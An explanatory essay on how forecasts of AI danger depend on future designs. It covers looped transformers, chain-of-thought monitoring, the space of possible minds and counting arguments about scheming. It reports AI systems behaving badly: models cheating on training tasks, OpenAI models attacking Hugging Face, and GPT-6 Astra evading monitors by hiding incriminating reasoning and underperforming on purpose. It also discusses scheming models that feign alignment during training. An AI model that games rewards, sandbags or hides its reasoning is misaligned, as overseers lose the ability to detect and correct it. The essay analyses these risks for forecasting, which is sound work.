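# How to reason about future AI designs that nobody has built yet

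## Why a forecast of AI danger depends on the design

Forecasters of danger from artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how likely future AI systems are to cause serious harm, such as large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over the systems. Every such estimate depends on an assumption about how those systems will be designed, because the same danger may be much more serious with one design than with another. Today's systems are only a partial guide, since the ones that worry forecasters most do not exist yet. Researchers also have no accepted theory of intelligence that they could use to work out which designs are possible, let alone which are likely.

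The *architecture* of an AI system means its parts, how they connect, and where in the system learning, memory, reasoning and goals are located. A traditional chess program has a simple architecture. One part searches ahead through possible moves, and another scores the positions the search reaches. The goal of winning is written into the scoring rule, where a programmer can read it, but nobody can point to a comparable rule in the network behind a chatbot.

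A *paradigm* is a recipe for building AI systems (an architecture, a training method and a kind of data) that most leading developers follow for a time. The current one produces large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a paradigm can change. They call changes "evolutions" if a large research community is already working on them with frontier-scale models, as with longer memory or learning after release. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a wholly new architecture, perhaps on hardware that imitates biological neurons. They think such shifts are nearly impossible to predict, but that this is no reason to ignore them.

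*Theoretical uncertainty* means not knowing which theory of intelligence is right. It is a more serious problem than not knowing the value of a quantity within an agreed theory. Genewein and colleagues face the milder problem when they estimate the growth of "effective compute", the computing power available for AI after allowing for better algorithms. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. Each factor may be off, but better measurement would reduce the error. It would not show whether the current approach can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability on most cognitive tasks) with more compute or is missing something else.

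AI builders disagree about what will lead to AGI, and some have changed their minds. At OpenAI, Jerry Tworek was a "reinforcement learning maximalist" who believed that large-scale training by reward was the last thing language models were missing. He now thinks that reinforcement learning has not led to AGI, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese-language article about two model leads who left OpenAI and Google to work on a next-generation architecture.

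### The recipe that most developers follow

Most leading AI systems start from the transformer, a type of neural network. A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of each connection between the units. The transformer adds a mechanism called attention, which lets the network draw on the most relevant parts of its input, such as the earlier words that show what a pronoun refers to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn such a network into a product.

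Developers first pre-train the network by feeding it enormous amounts of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and having it predict the next token. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't trained for a particular task.

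In post-training, developers show the model examples of the behaviour they want, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's outputs and penalises others. For some tasks the reward is based on human preferences, while in mathematics and programming a checker can verify the answer. Genewein and colleagues write that over the past year the stages after pre-training have begun to use as much computing power as pre-training, and even more.

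Models also do further computation as they produce each answer. A network can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers, a limit that researchers call its depth (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). To go further, the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back as input, and this running text is called its *chain of thought*. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 a project called "RLSlow" produced the first results that convinced his team they could scale this kind of training.

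Developers connect the model to tools such as web search and code execution, and to "scaffolding", software that lets it plan, pursue goals and act on the world. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with an interface, filters and web access. Architecture covers the whole system, so memory may be stored in a database and a goal in written instructions. The model's weights mostly stay fixed after training, so it does not learn from its conversations as an employee would, though its developers may later fine-tune it again or connect it to newer facts.

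This outline still holds at the end of 2026. The most disputed change is inside the network. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, uses "looped transformers" for part of its architecture. In an ordinary transformer, a token passes through the layers once, from bottom to top. In a looped one, it passes through the same block of layers several times, and each pass starts from the output of the previous one, without producing text in between. Looped networks are attractive because they can need less computing power. Kahn cites studies in which they matched standard networks with 50 to 90 per cent less.

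Memory in AI models has changed less than the marketing suggests. Mobile Computing Today's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Wonder models, new in October, retain information across conversations and retrieve it when a task needs it. That sounds more like a store outside the weights than a network that keeps learning. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the features that researchers are still trying to add, and report "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach will not reach AGI.

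### Reasoning in text or in internal states

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the design of an ordinary transformer lets overseers read some of its reasoning. While the network processes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write a token and read it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which people can usually follow because the model learned its language from people. A second program can then scan the text and block a suspicious action. Models that cheat on their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. Several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that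 reading the chains of thought was one of the few ways to work out what had happened.

Korbak and colleagues limit their argument to tasks hard enough to need written steps. They note that some harmful acts take little reasoning, and that a model may write harmless-looking text while the revealing part of its reasoning stays inside the network.

Looping weakens the premise that a model has to write out long reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has 60 layers and runs 20 of them four times and the other 40 once. It can then take 120 steps in a row before it has to write anything, compared with 60 without looping. A few loops only raise the limit, but enough of them could remove the need to write at all. OpenAI's researchers replied to their critics that they had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stays legible. Pachocki added that he expected monitoring to get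 harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. The overview does not name looping as the cause, and a later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), suggests that several causes work together. It found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, but so does getting better at plain text prediction. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also increase a model's control over what it writes. The study treats measures of unwritten reasoning and of this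 control as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that monitoring will get harder as models scale. OpenAI also found that the later GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests (quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

An overseer can still learn something about a model whose reasoning is hidden. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared small models (about one billion parameters) that solved mathematics and common-sense questions either with written steps or with intermediate states that never became text. They added the correct answer to the question as a hint and tested whether a monitor could tell, from that run alone, that the hint had changed the model's answer. The most consistent monitor, for both ways of reasoning, was a probe, a small classifier that reads the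 network's internal activity as it produces the answer. Written steps helped mainly in mathematics, where the working and the answer might not match.

This result is only partly reassuring. A one-sentence hint in a tiny model is very different from a concealed plan in a frontier system, and the probe needed access to the model's internals and labelled examples of the behaviour to train on.

### One planner or many services

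A forecast depends just as much on where a design holds its goals. If a single system keeps one goal for months and plans towards it, then having more money, having more computing power and staying switched on would help it achieve almost any goal. Genewein and colleagues define *instrumental convergence* as the tendency of agents to pursue such universally useful sub-goals, whatever their final goals. The system may therefore have a reason to resist correction even if nobody gave it a harmful aim.

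A design made up of many limited services gives forecasters much less reason to worry about machines resisting shutdown. One service translates a letter, another checks an invoice, and each stops when its job is done, so none has a project that a shutdown would spoil. The services can still do damage through misuse or through errors that pass from one to the next.

Developers are building both goal-directed agents and narrow models. Mobile Computing Today describes a Muse Wonder feature that keeps an agent working towards a set objective and has it try other approaches when one fails. PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Microsoft and Cloudflare have launched models that only pick from fixed options. Microsoft claims a 35-fold gain in speed over OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and, from a single internal test, a cost 200 times lower. These are the vendor's own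 figures, but even a fraction of that saving would give firms a reason to use narrow models wherever they suffice.

Genewein and colleagues, citing Eric Drexler's 2019 work on AI as a set of services, suggest that markets of services and tools could give rise to "group agents", collectives with motivations that none of their members has. A forecast that assumes AI will consist of limited services therefore depends on whether those services stay separate.

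### The sum over designs

Probability theory has a simple rule for combining views about designs with views about dangers. Let D stand for one particular danger, say that an AI system escapes human control before a given year, and let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on stand for the possible designs of the leading systems at that time. Then:

P(D) = P(A₁) × P(D | A₁) + P(A₂) × P(D | A₂) + P(A₃) × P(D | A₃) + …

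P(A₁), the weight of design A₁, is the probability that the leading systems will have that design. P(D | A₁), its conditional danger, is the probability of D if they do. The rule holds only if the designs exclude one another and together cover every case, so that the weights add up to 1.

The figures in this example are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Design of the leading systems | Conditional danger | Weight, earlier forecast | Product | Weight, later forecast | Product |
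|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in readable text | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Reasons partly in internal states | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Reasons wholly in internal states | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Sum | | 1.0 | **0.20** | 1.0 | **0.32** |

The forecast rises from 0.20 to 0.32 even though the forecaster has not changed her view of how dangerous any single design is. She has moved a weight of 0.3 from systems that reason in readable text to systems that reason wholly in internal states. Her danger estimates for those two designs differ by 0.4, so the forecast rises by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If she had thought all three designs equally dangerous, moving the weights would not have changed the forecast.

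Two forecasters can agree on the overall danger of future AI and still disagree about particular designs. Suppose both put the overall danger at 0.2, but one assigns 0.2 to every design while the other assigns 0.5 to systems that reason wholly in internal states. If those systems become standard, the first forecast stays at 0.2 and the second rises to 0.5.

The dispute over Astra is easier to follow in these terms. Several of the experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was making a claim about weights when he told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

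OpenAI's alignment tests bear on conditional danger instead. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a system can be harder to monitor and still misbehave less on the available tests. It is open to dispute how much this should reassure us, and thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

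Finding the inputs is harder than multiplying them. A forecaster must first decide which designs to list, and the three lines above omit any design that nobody has thought of. She then needs a source for the weights, but no record exists of how often each kind of advanced AI is built. She also needs a source for the conditional dangers, even though nobody has been able to observe these machines.

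## The space of possible minds, and why its size gives no probabilities

A forecaster worried about missing a design might try to list every possible one. Researchers call that complete list *the space of possible minds*, and several well-known arguments about AI danger start from its enormous size. A *design space* is a set of possible AI designs together with a stated way of describing each one. Without a way of describing designs, nobody can work out how much of the space a given group of them takes up.

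### Where the idea comes from

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, introduced the idea of a space of possible minds in a 1984 paper. He described a space with many separate divisions and "not two but many extremes" (quoted in Ball, *The Book of Minds*, 2022), and he thought it fruitless to look for a single line between things with minds and things without. At one extreme are devices such as thermostats, which most people would not call minds. Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different systems can and cannot do, such as recognising a face or solving a problem, and then explain which mechanisms account for the differences.

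The space of possible minds includes far more than the minds we know. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes extraterrestrial intelligence, creatures that could have evolved but didn't, and every kind of AI that anyone might build.

*What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (Sloman, 1996) pairs the space of designs with a space of *niches*, which are sets of requirements. A design can suit one niche and fail in another. In Sloman's example, a machine could easily pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation, and still be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely. He therefore expected trade-offs that depend on what the system is for, rather than a single right architecture.

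Some design changes are gradual, such as making a system faster, while others are discontinuous. A purely *reactive* system responds as soon as something triggers it, and Sloman suggests that insects may work this way. A *deliberative* system can represent several possible actions and compare them before acting. Making a reactive system faster does not give it that ability.

In 1996 Sloman wrote that researchers were not yet in a position to choose one architecture, or even a class of them. In 2010 he complained in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* that the field still had no good set of concepts for describing and comparing designs. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure the space of possible minds, because measurement needs agreed units.

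Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, drew the best-known map of the space in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). All of humanity is a tiny dot on it. The region around the dot contains minds that might be much smarter than ours but that we would still recognise as people, and the region around that contains everything such minds might grow into. The rest of the map is minds-in-general. Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, but two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Yudkowsky concludes that asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question, because it treats them as a natural class.

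In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) made the idea more precise by treating every mind as a program. He reasons that if software can simulate a human brain, then human minds, animal minds and AI systems are all programs that show intelligence once they have a real or simulated body. A program is a string of zeros and ones, which can be read as a whole number, so every mind has its own number. To show that there are infinitely many minds, he takes a mind whose favourite number is N, copies it with the favourite number changed to N + 1, and repeats this without end. The set of minds is therefore infinite but *countable*, which means that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

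This makes it impossible to treat all minds as equally probable. Probabilities must add up to exactly 1. If every mind in the row had the same probability above zero, the total would pass 1 after enough minds, and if every mind had probability zero, the total would be zero. Some minds must therefore be more probable than others, and the proof doesn't show which. Such a count may also have little to do with danger, because Yampolskiy counts two systems that differ only in their favourite number as two minds, while a forecaster would treat them as one design.

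### Possible, buildable and likely

People arguing about possible minds often switch between four sets of designs without saying so. For each set, the table gives an example that is not in the set below it.

| Set of designs | What it takes to belong | Example that gets no further |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | The description contains no contradiction | A planner that solves problems of any size by trying every possible answer |
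| Physically possible | The laws of nature allow it | A complete brain that forms by chance out of drifting particles |
| Reachable by known engineering | Builders know how to get there from the methods, parts and data they have | A new version of a 1980s program made of hand-written rules |
| Likely to appear | Somebody has the means and a reason to build it | |

The first two examples come from Yampolskiy. A planner with infinite computing power could solve any problem by brute force, but no physical machine has infinite computing power. The chance-formed brain, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain, is barely possible, but no engineer could make one on purpose. Whether a design can be built may also depend on the method. Sloman thought it might be physically impossible to assemble an adult human brain from parts, but possible to grow one in a laboratory.

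Each set lies inside the one above it, except the bottom one. The designs likely to appear are not all reachable by present methods, because by 2040 somebody may well build a system using engineering that nobody knows today.

A forecast needs probabilities for the last row of the table, and facts about the first row help little in estimating them. Nobody will build a design that contradicts itself, but the existence of countless consistent designs does not show which one a company will choose. Yudkowsky's map can mislead on this point because it is a sketch, and its areas do not represent quantities. SE Gyges, a blogger sharply critical of MIRI, complains in *Counting Arguments and AI* that the minds people have any reasonable chance of creating take up about half of the drawing, though they are a tiny part of all possible minds.

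### A billion choices and the claims they threaten

Yudkowsky used the size of the space to argue against sweeping claims. The version in Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, has these steps:

1. Designing a mind involves at least a billion choices between two options.
2. There are therefore at least 2^1,000,000,000 different designs, a number with more than 300 million digits.
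3. The claim "every possible mind has property P" is false if even one of those designs lacks P.
4. The claim therefore has 2^1,000,000,000 chances to be false, while "at least one possible mind has P" has as many chances to be true.

The 2008 essay uses a trillion bits instead of a billion choices, and a LessWrong page that Gyges quotes uses a million. The exact figure evidently doesn't matter, since any of them makes the space of possible minds astronomically large.

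The second step assumes that every combination of choices gives a working mind. Most combinations might give a program that crashes, but this is a small problem because a tiny fraction of such a huge number would still be huge. The weak point is the word "chances", which suggests that each design has an independent chance of lacking P. If that were true, the reasoning would be overwhelming. With an independent one-in-a-million chance for each design, the probability that all of only ten million designs had P would be about 1 in 22,000. For 2^1,000,000,000 designs, it would be practically zero.

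But the designs are not independent, because a single reason can make a statement true of all of them. The statement that n² + n is even for every whole number n has infinitely many chances to be false, yet it is true in every case, because n² + n equals n × (n + 1), and one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. Similarly, if physics rules out signals that travel faster than light, then no mind receives one, however many designs there are.

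Selection can give every design that people build a trait that few possible designs have. Hardly any of the possible neural networks of a given size produce grammatical English, but every commercial chatbot for English speakers does, because developers train for it and would not release a model that failed.

Under Yudkowsky's argument, anyone who makes a universal claim about AI still has to justify it. Someone who is sure that every sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind has to name a law or process that would make it so. Being unable to imagine a clever machine being cruel is not enough. Yudkowsky suspects that people often reach such claims by imagining what they would do in the machine's place. A pessimist who is sure that every advanced AI will seek power has to meet the same standard. Claims about a narrow class need less support, because models that share an architecture, a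 training method and much of their data have something in common that could make a generalisation true, as humans do.

The argument doesn't support claims about what is probable. Arbital allows that most minds might share some properties, and adds that if most designs have a property we dislike, we may be able to find an unusual one that lacks it.

### When the larger number is the better bet

A *counting argument* goes further and concludes that an outcome is probable because more of the possible cases lead to it. This inference is sometimes sound. For example, your lottery ticket will probably lose, because most tickets lose and the draw gives every ticket the same chance. When nobody knows how the draw works, people often use the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities they have no reason to distinguish.

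In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that shows what can go wrong. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If you draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

One way to answer is to choose the two ends of the chord at random. We can turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The three corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite the first corner, so the probability is 1/3.

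Another way is to pick any radius, choose a point along it at random, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, which has probability 1/2.

One can also choose the chord's midpoint at random. Every point inside the circle, except the centre, is the midpoint of just one chord. The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint lies within r/2 of the centre, inside a smaller circle of area π(r/2)². The whole circle has an area of πr², so the probability is 1/4.

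All three calculations are correct. The first gives equal probability to equal arcs, the second to equal distances and the third to equal areas, and equal distances do not correspond to equal areas. A rule that assigns a size or probability to each region of a space is called a *measure*, and the word "random" in Bertrand's problem does not specify one. The problem has a single answer once we know how the chords are produced. For example, if darts land evenly across the disc and each hole marks the midpoint of a chord, the answer is 1/4.

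The same trouble arises with AI. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about which design the leading systems of 2040 will have. If she divides the possibilities into "based on a language model" and "other", indifference assigns language models a probability of 1/2. If she lists four families (language models, brain simulations, hand-written rules and programs bred by artificial evolution), it assigns them 1/4. If she puts the probability of danger at 0.1 for language models and 0.5 for everything else, her overall forecast is 0.30 with the first list and 0.40 with the second, although she has learned nothing new.

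A finer list doesn't solve this problem, and neither does using numbers. If the first system of some kind will need between 10^26 and 10^28 computing operations to train, the probability that it needs fewer than 10^27 depends on what we treat as equally likely. The probability is 1/11 if every number of operations in the range is equally likely, but 1/2 if every value of the exponent is.

Some philosophers have tried to rescue the principle by restricting it. Michael Huemer proposes that if one variable explains another, we should apply indifference only to the explanatory one. For AI designs, the explanation is the *generating process*, meaning the research, funding, training and selection that determine which designs people build. So even with Huemer's restriction, a forecaster would have to study that process before assigning equal probabilities to anything.

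### The dispute over scheming

The fullest debate about counting concerns *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can later pursue some other goal. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives two versions of the argument for expecting it. In the "strict" version, a model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since pretending to be helpful would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce one. In the "hazy" version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a reason to rule it out. Carlsmith finds the hazy version more persuasive, though he admits it is "not especially principled".

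Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the strict argument with a parody. A network *overfits* when it memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. A network that succeeds on new examples has to compute something fairly specific, while an overfitted one can do almost anything outside the training set. So there are far more ways to overfit, and by the same logic training should nearly always produce overfitting.

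They work this out for a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair, or about 10^430,100,828. The network trained on 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right. The network learned to add, even though the fraction of these assignments that also get at least half of the other problems right was too small for their software to compute.

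Some networks fit their training data but fail on new examples, and they are not far from the networks that work. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks had near-perfect scores in training but scored under 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary training from the same region reached 98.5 per cent on new examples, so it seems to avoid the bad networks, however many there are.

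This is strong evidence against treating training as a random draw from all the input-output rules that fit the data. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had defended counting arguments for deceptive AI, replied that one should count the settings of a network's weights, and that he had never meant to count input-output rules. Many settings can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a network is a program with room for 8 million bits, and that a general method for addition takes up 8,000 of them. The other 7,992,000 can have any value without affecting the result, so 2^7,992,000 settings add correctly. A table that stores the training examples one by one might take up 4 million bits, which leaves only 2^4,000,000 settings, whatever the network does with new examples. In general, a solution that needs k bits occupies a fraction 2^−k of all the settings, so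 each extra bit halves its share.

The result is a *length-weighted prior*. A prior is a set of probabilities one holds before seeing the relevant evidence, and this one favours whatever takes less code to write down. Hubinger measures simplicity by code length, as Carlsmith points out in his report. With this prior, one expects networks to handle new examples, and they do, so the parody doesn't refute Hubinger's version of the argument.

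The same prior's implications for scheming are less clear. In the discussion under the essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are equivalent. He reasons that a program that takes its goal from arbitrary bits in a certain place is shorter than one that spells out "helpfulness", and that most ways of filling in those bits give a goal nobody wanted. A critic in the same thread asked what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, one can be quite confident that its bias is near 0.6, even though almost every conceivable value is wrong.

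The critic also cited an experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing agent on levels in which a coin always lay at the far right, and it learned to go right instead of fetching the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to fix this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted the new examples. Byrnes answers that such examples cannot help with a capable schemer, which gives the right answer in training regardless of what it wants. The agents in that game were nowhere near capable of this. He accepts, however, that counting gives negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think that training will not produce this kind of scheming, so the counting argument depends on what training can produce.

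Simplicity also has to be measured somehow. Belrose and Pope point out that if we choose a coding language that gives likely things short codes, then "simple" just means "likely". A different language changes the code lengths, and a difference of 20 bits changes a program's prior weight by a factor of about a million. Code length also doesn't reflect how long a program takes to run. A deceptive system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, so a prior that penalises long computations would make deception less probable.

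Carlsmith replied to the parody by accepting that his kind of reasoning would have given overfitting substantial weight in advance. He did not think this would have been unreasonable before anyone had seen the evidence. He also did not think that good news about overfitting should make us confident about scheming while we don't know what training favours. His reply seems fair, because the addition network shows that training strongly favours some solutions over others, but it doesn't show which goals training favours.

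For the same reason, Belrose and Pope are too confident when they put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't make scheming improbable, so a figure that low needs separate evidence. They offer some, including the claim that trained networks behave like collections of shallow ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement. That may be true of one pass through a network, but it is much less reassuring about models that write out thousands of words of reasoning, or that run the same layers repeatedly, as GPT-6 Astra does.

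### Whether counting is still weak evidence

In 2026, Gyges compared MIRI's reasoning with a creationist calculation that working proteins are so rare among possible proteins (one in 10^77, say) that none could have arisen by chance. The calculation fails because natural selection keeps what works and builds on it, and because working proteins resemble one another. For example, the proteins we use to see red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so one can evolve into the other fairly easily. Gyges argues that AI developers likewise start from existing systems and train on data that people produced, rather than drawing minds at random, which makes systems with some trace of human concerns much easier to reach than the size of the space suggests.

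That is a good reason to ignore the size of the whole space, but a poor reason to feel safe. In evolution, selection produced venom as well as working eyes. A training process that draws on human data can pick up human malice as well as kindness, and Gyges concedes that careless developers could still cause a catastrophe. He also claims that it is hard to see how small steps could suddenly go very wrong unless researchers misjudge the size of a step or how well they understand their systems, but forecasters who worry about AI expect such misjudgements.

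In May 2026, contributors to the forum LessWrong debated whether the size of the space still provides any evidence about future AI. One argued that friendly goals take up a tiny share of the space under almost any measure, unless someone builds a preference for them into the measure. He concluded that we should start out pessimistic even without knowing the right measure. His opponent replied that hardly any of the DNA strings that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs. Even so, it is not very hard to set up a selection process that makes legs common. Nobody knows how hard it would be to set up a process that reliably produces AI that leaves people alive. The opponent agreed that counting gives some evidence, but said this evidence gets weaker the more the count differs from how developers actually train their systems.

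A count of possibilities is informative to the extent that the process choosing among them leaves the outcome to chance. A lottery draw doesn't depend on the numbers on the tickets, so counting the tickets gives the odds. Developers check very thoroughly whether a chatbot writes grammatical sentences, so counting the possible networks that don't is useless. What a model would do in a situation unlike any test falls between these cases. Training does not check that behaviour directly, so a long list of possible behaviours is some reason for concern. But habits learned in training carry over to new situations, as they did in the addition network, and nobody can yet calculate how far. A count can therefore justify investigating a danger, but it can't give the danger's probability.

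### Taking the probabilities from the people who build the systems

A forecaster can estimate how designs come into being instead of measuring the space of minds. Very roughly, a design becomes the leading one if people work on it, the work succeeds in time, and developers then adopt it. For every design on her list, she can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the three probabilities. She then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the weights add up to 1. Here is an example with made-up figures.

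| Design | Share of research effort | Chance of success in time | Chance of adoption after success | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in readable text | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.74 |
| Reasons mostly in internal states | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.25 |
| New architecture on brain-like hardware | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

This calculation doesn't use the number of conceivable designs. If someone invented a thousand more kinds of brain-like hardware on paper, the weights would stay the same until people began working on that hardware. The weights change with news about the world. For example, if lower running costs raised the second design's chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.9, its weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.37.

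The three columns need different kinds of evidence. Budgets, job advertisements and publications show where the effort is going, although companies keep much of this secret. The chance of adoption depends on what customers pay for, what rivals offer and what regulators permit, which Sloman would call the niche. The savings in computing power that researchers report for looped networks belong in this column. The chance of success is the hardest to estimate because, without an accepted theory of intelligence, forecasters have to rely on the track record of similar research and on the judgement of people who may have a commercial interest.

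She needs separate evidence for how dangerous each design would be. Experiments like the one with the coin help because they show which behaviour training produces when several would fit the examples. Gyges compares AI developers to a civil engineer, who can judge whether a bridge will hold without listing every possible arrangement of steel and concrete. But the engineer has a well-tested theory of how steel behaves under load. AI developers have plenty of measurements of the systems they have already built, but no comparable theory for working out how far those measurements apply to a new one.

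The method also gives no weight to a design that nobody is working on today, even if everybody ends up using it in 2040.

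## Drawing a map of the designs that might be built

A forecaster can give weight only to designs on her list, so it matters how she makes the list. She can list families of designs, each built around one central idea, as most discussions of AI's future do. This keeps the list close to what research groups are doing. Alternatively, she can list the features in which designs differ and combine them in every possible way, which can turn up designs that no group has pursued.

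### Families of designs

Most of the money is going into *scaled language-model agents*, which keep today's approach and add larger models, more reinforcement learning, more tools and longer tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all build them. The achievements that Genewein and colleagues list include one AI run that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and another that found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. They count learning after release, handling very long inputs and planning reliably among the weak points.

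Other researchers want to start from a *world model*, a part of the system that predicts what will happen next and how each possible action would change it. The system tries out actions inside the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. The best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company for this work. In the design he published in 2022, the world model predicts an abstract summary of the next moment instead of every pixel, so it doesn't have to guess how each leaf on a tree will move. A separate module scores the predicted outcomes. This would put the system's goals in a known place, but the system learns part of the scoring itself, and overseers might not be able to read that part.

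Planning with a learned model works well in games and simulations. In 2025 Meta used this method with its V-JEPA 2 model to make robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories the model had not been trained on. Nobody has yet shown such a system doing anything close to the range of work that language models do.

Genewein and colleagues discuss one reason to learn from raw observation, which they call the "abstraction barrier". Suppose developers trained a language model on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Newton. The model would probably never arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. Today's models may be limited in the same way to recombining human ideas. Far too little text survives from before Newton to run this experiment, so the prediction remains an intuition.

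*Neural-symbolic hybrids* join a neural network to a program that follows explicit rules. They already work where somebody can write a reliable checker. In DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model writes candidate programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the model builds on the best ones in the next round. Mathematicians similarly use AI to write formal proofs, and a program called Lean checks every step. Genewein and colleagues cite a batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs.

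In the draft paper *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) proposes extending this to AI in general by enclosing the network in a rule-based world model that can veto its actions. He compares a neural network to a multiplying machine that looks up its answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Even if the machine passes 120 tests, he argues, we know nothing about its next answer. That claim is too strong for neural networks, because the addition network discussed earlier solved problems it had never seen. His more useful point is that the world model would have to predict human reactions as well as physical effects, and nobody knows how to write rules for human reactions.

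*Brain-like designs* borrow some of the brain's machinery. Their units may send short pulses, as neurons do, and run on "neuromorphic" chips that keep memory and computation close together. Companies such as Intel and IBM have built these chips, and university groups work on the networks. Genewein and colleagues mention brain-like designs only as a possible paradigm shift that might save data or energy, and none of the leading general-purpose models works this way. A *brain emulation* would copy one particular brain by scanning its cells and connections and simulating them on a computer. Neuroscientists have mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, but that is a long way from emulating a human brain.

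In a *collective of agents*, many AI systems divide the work. Genewein and colleagues imagine a fully automated corporation whose AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly instead of through layers of managers. Google has built a system in which agents propose and compare hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. So far, collectives gain mostly from working in parallel. The agents are often the same model with different instructions, and it is unclear whether a group of them can do things that one could not.

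The last family consists of *designs found by AI systems that do AI research*. Automated searches already pick network layouts and training settings, and AlphaEvolve has improved matrix multiplication and chip circuits. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could improve AI: changing the code or hardware, producing data and tools that later systems learn from, or organising itself into specialists. Changing the code might yield a better transformer or a quite unfamiliar design.

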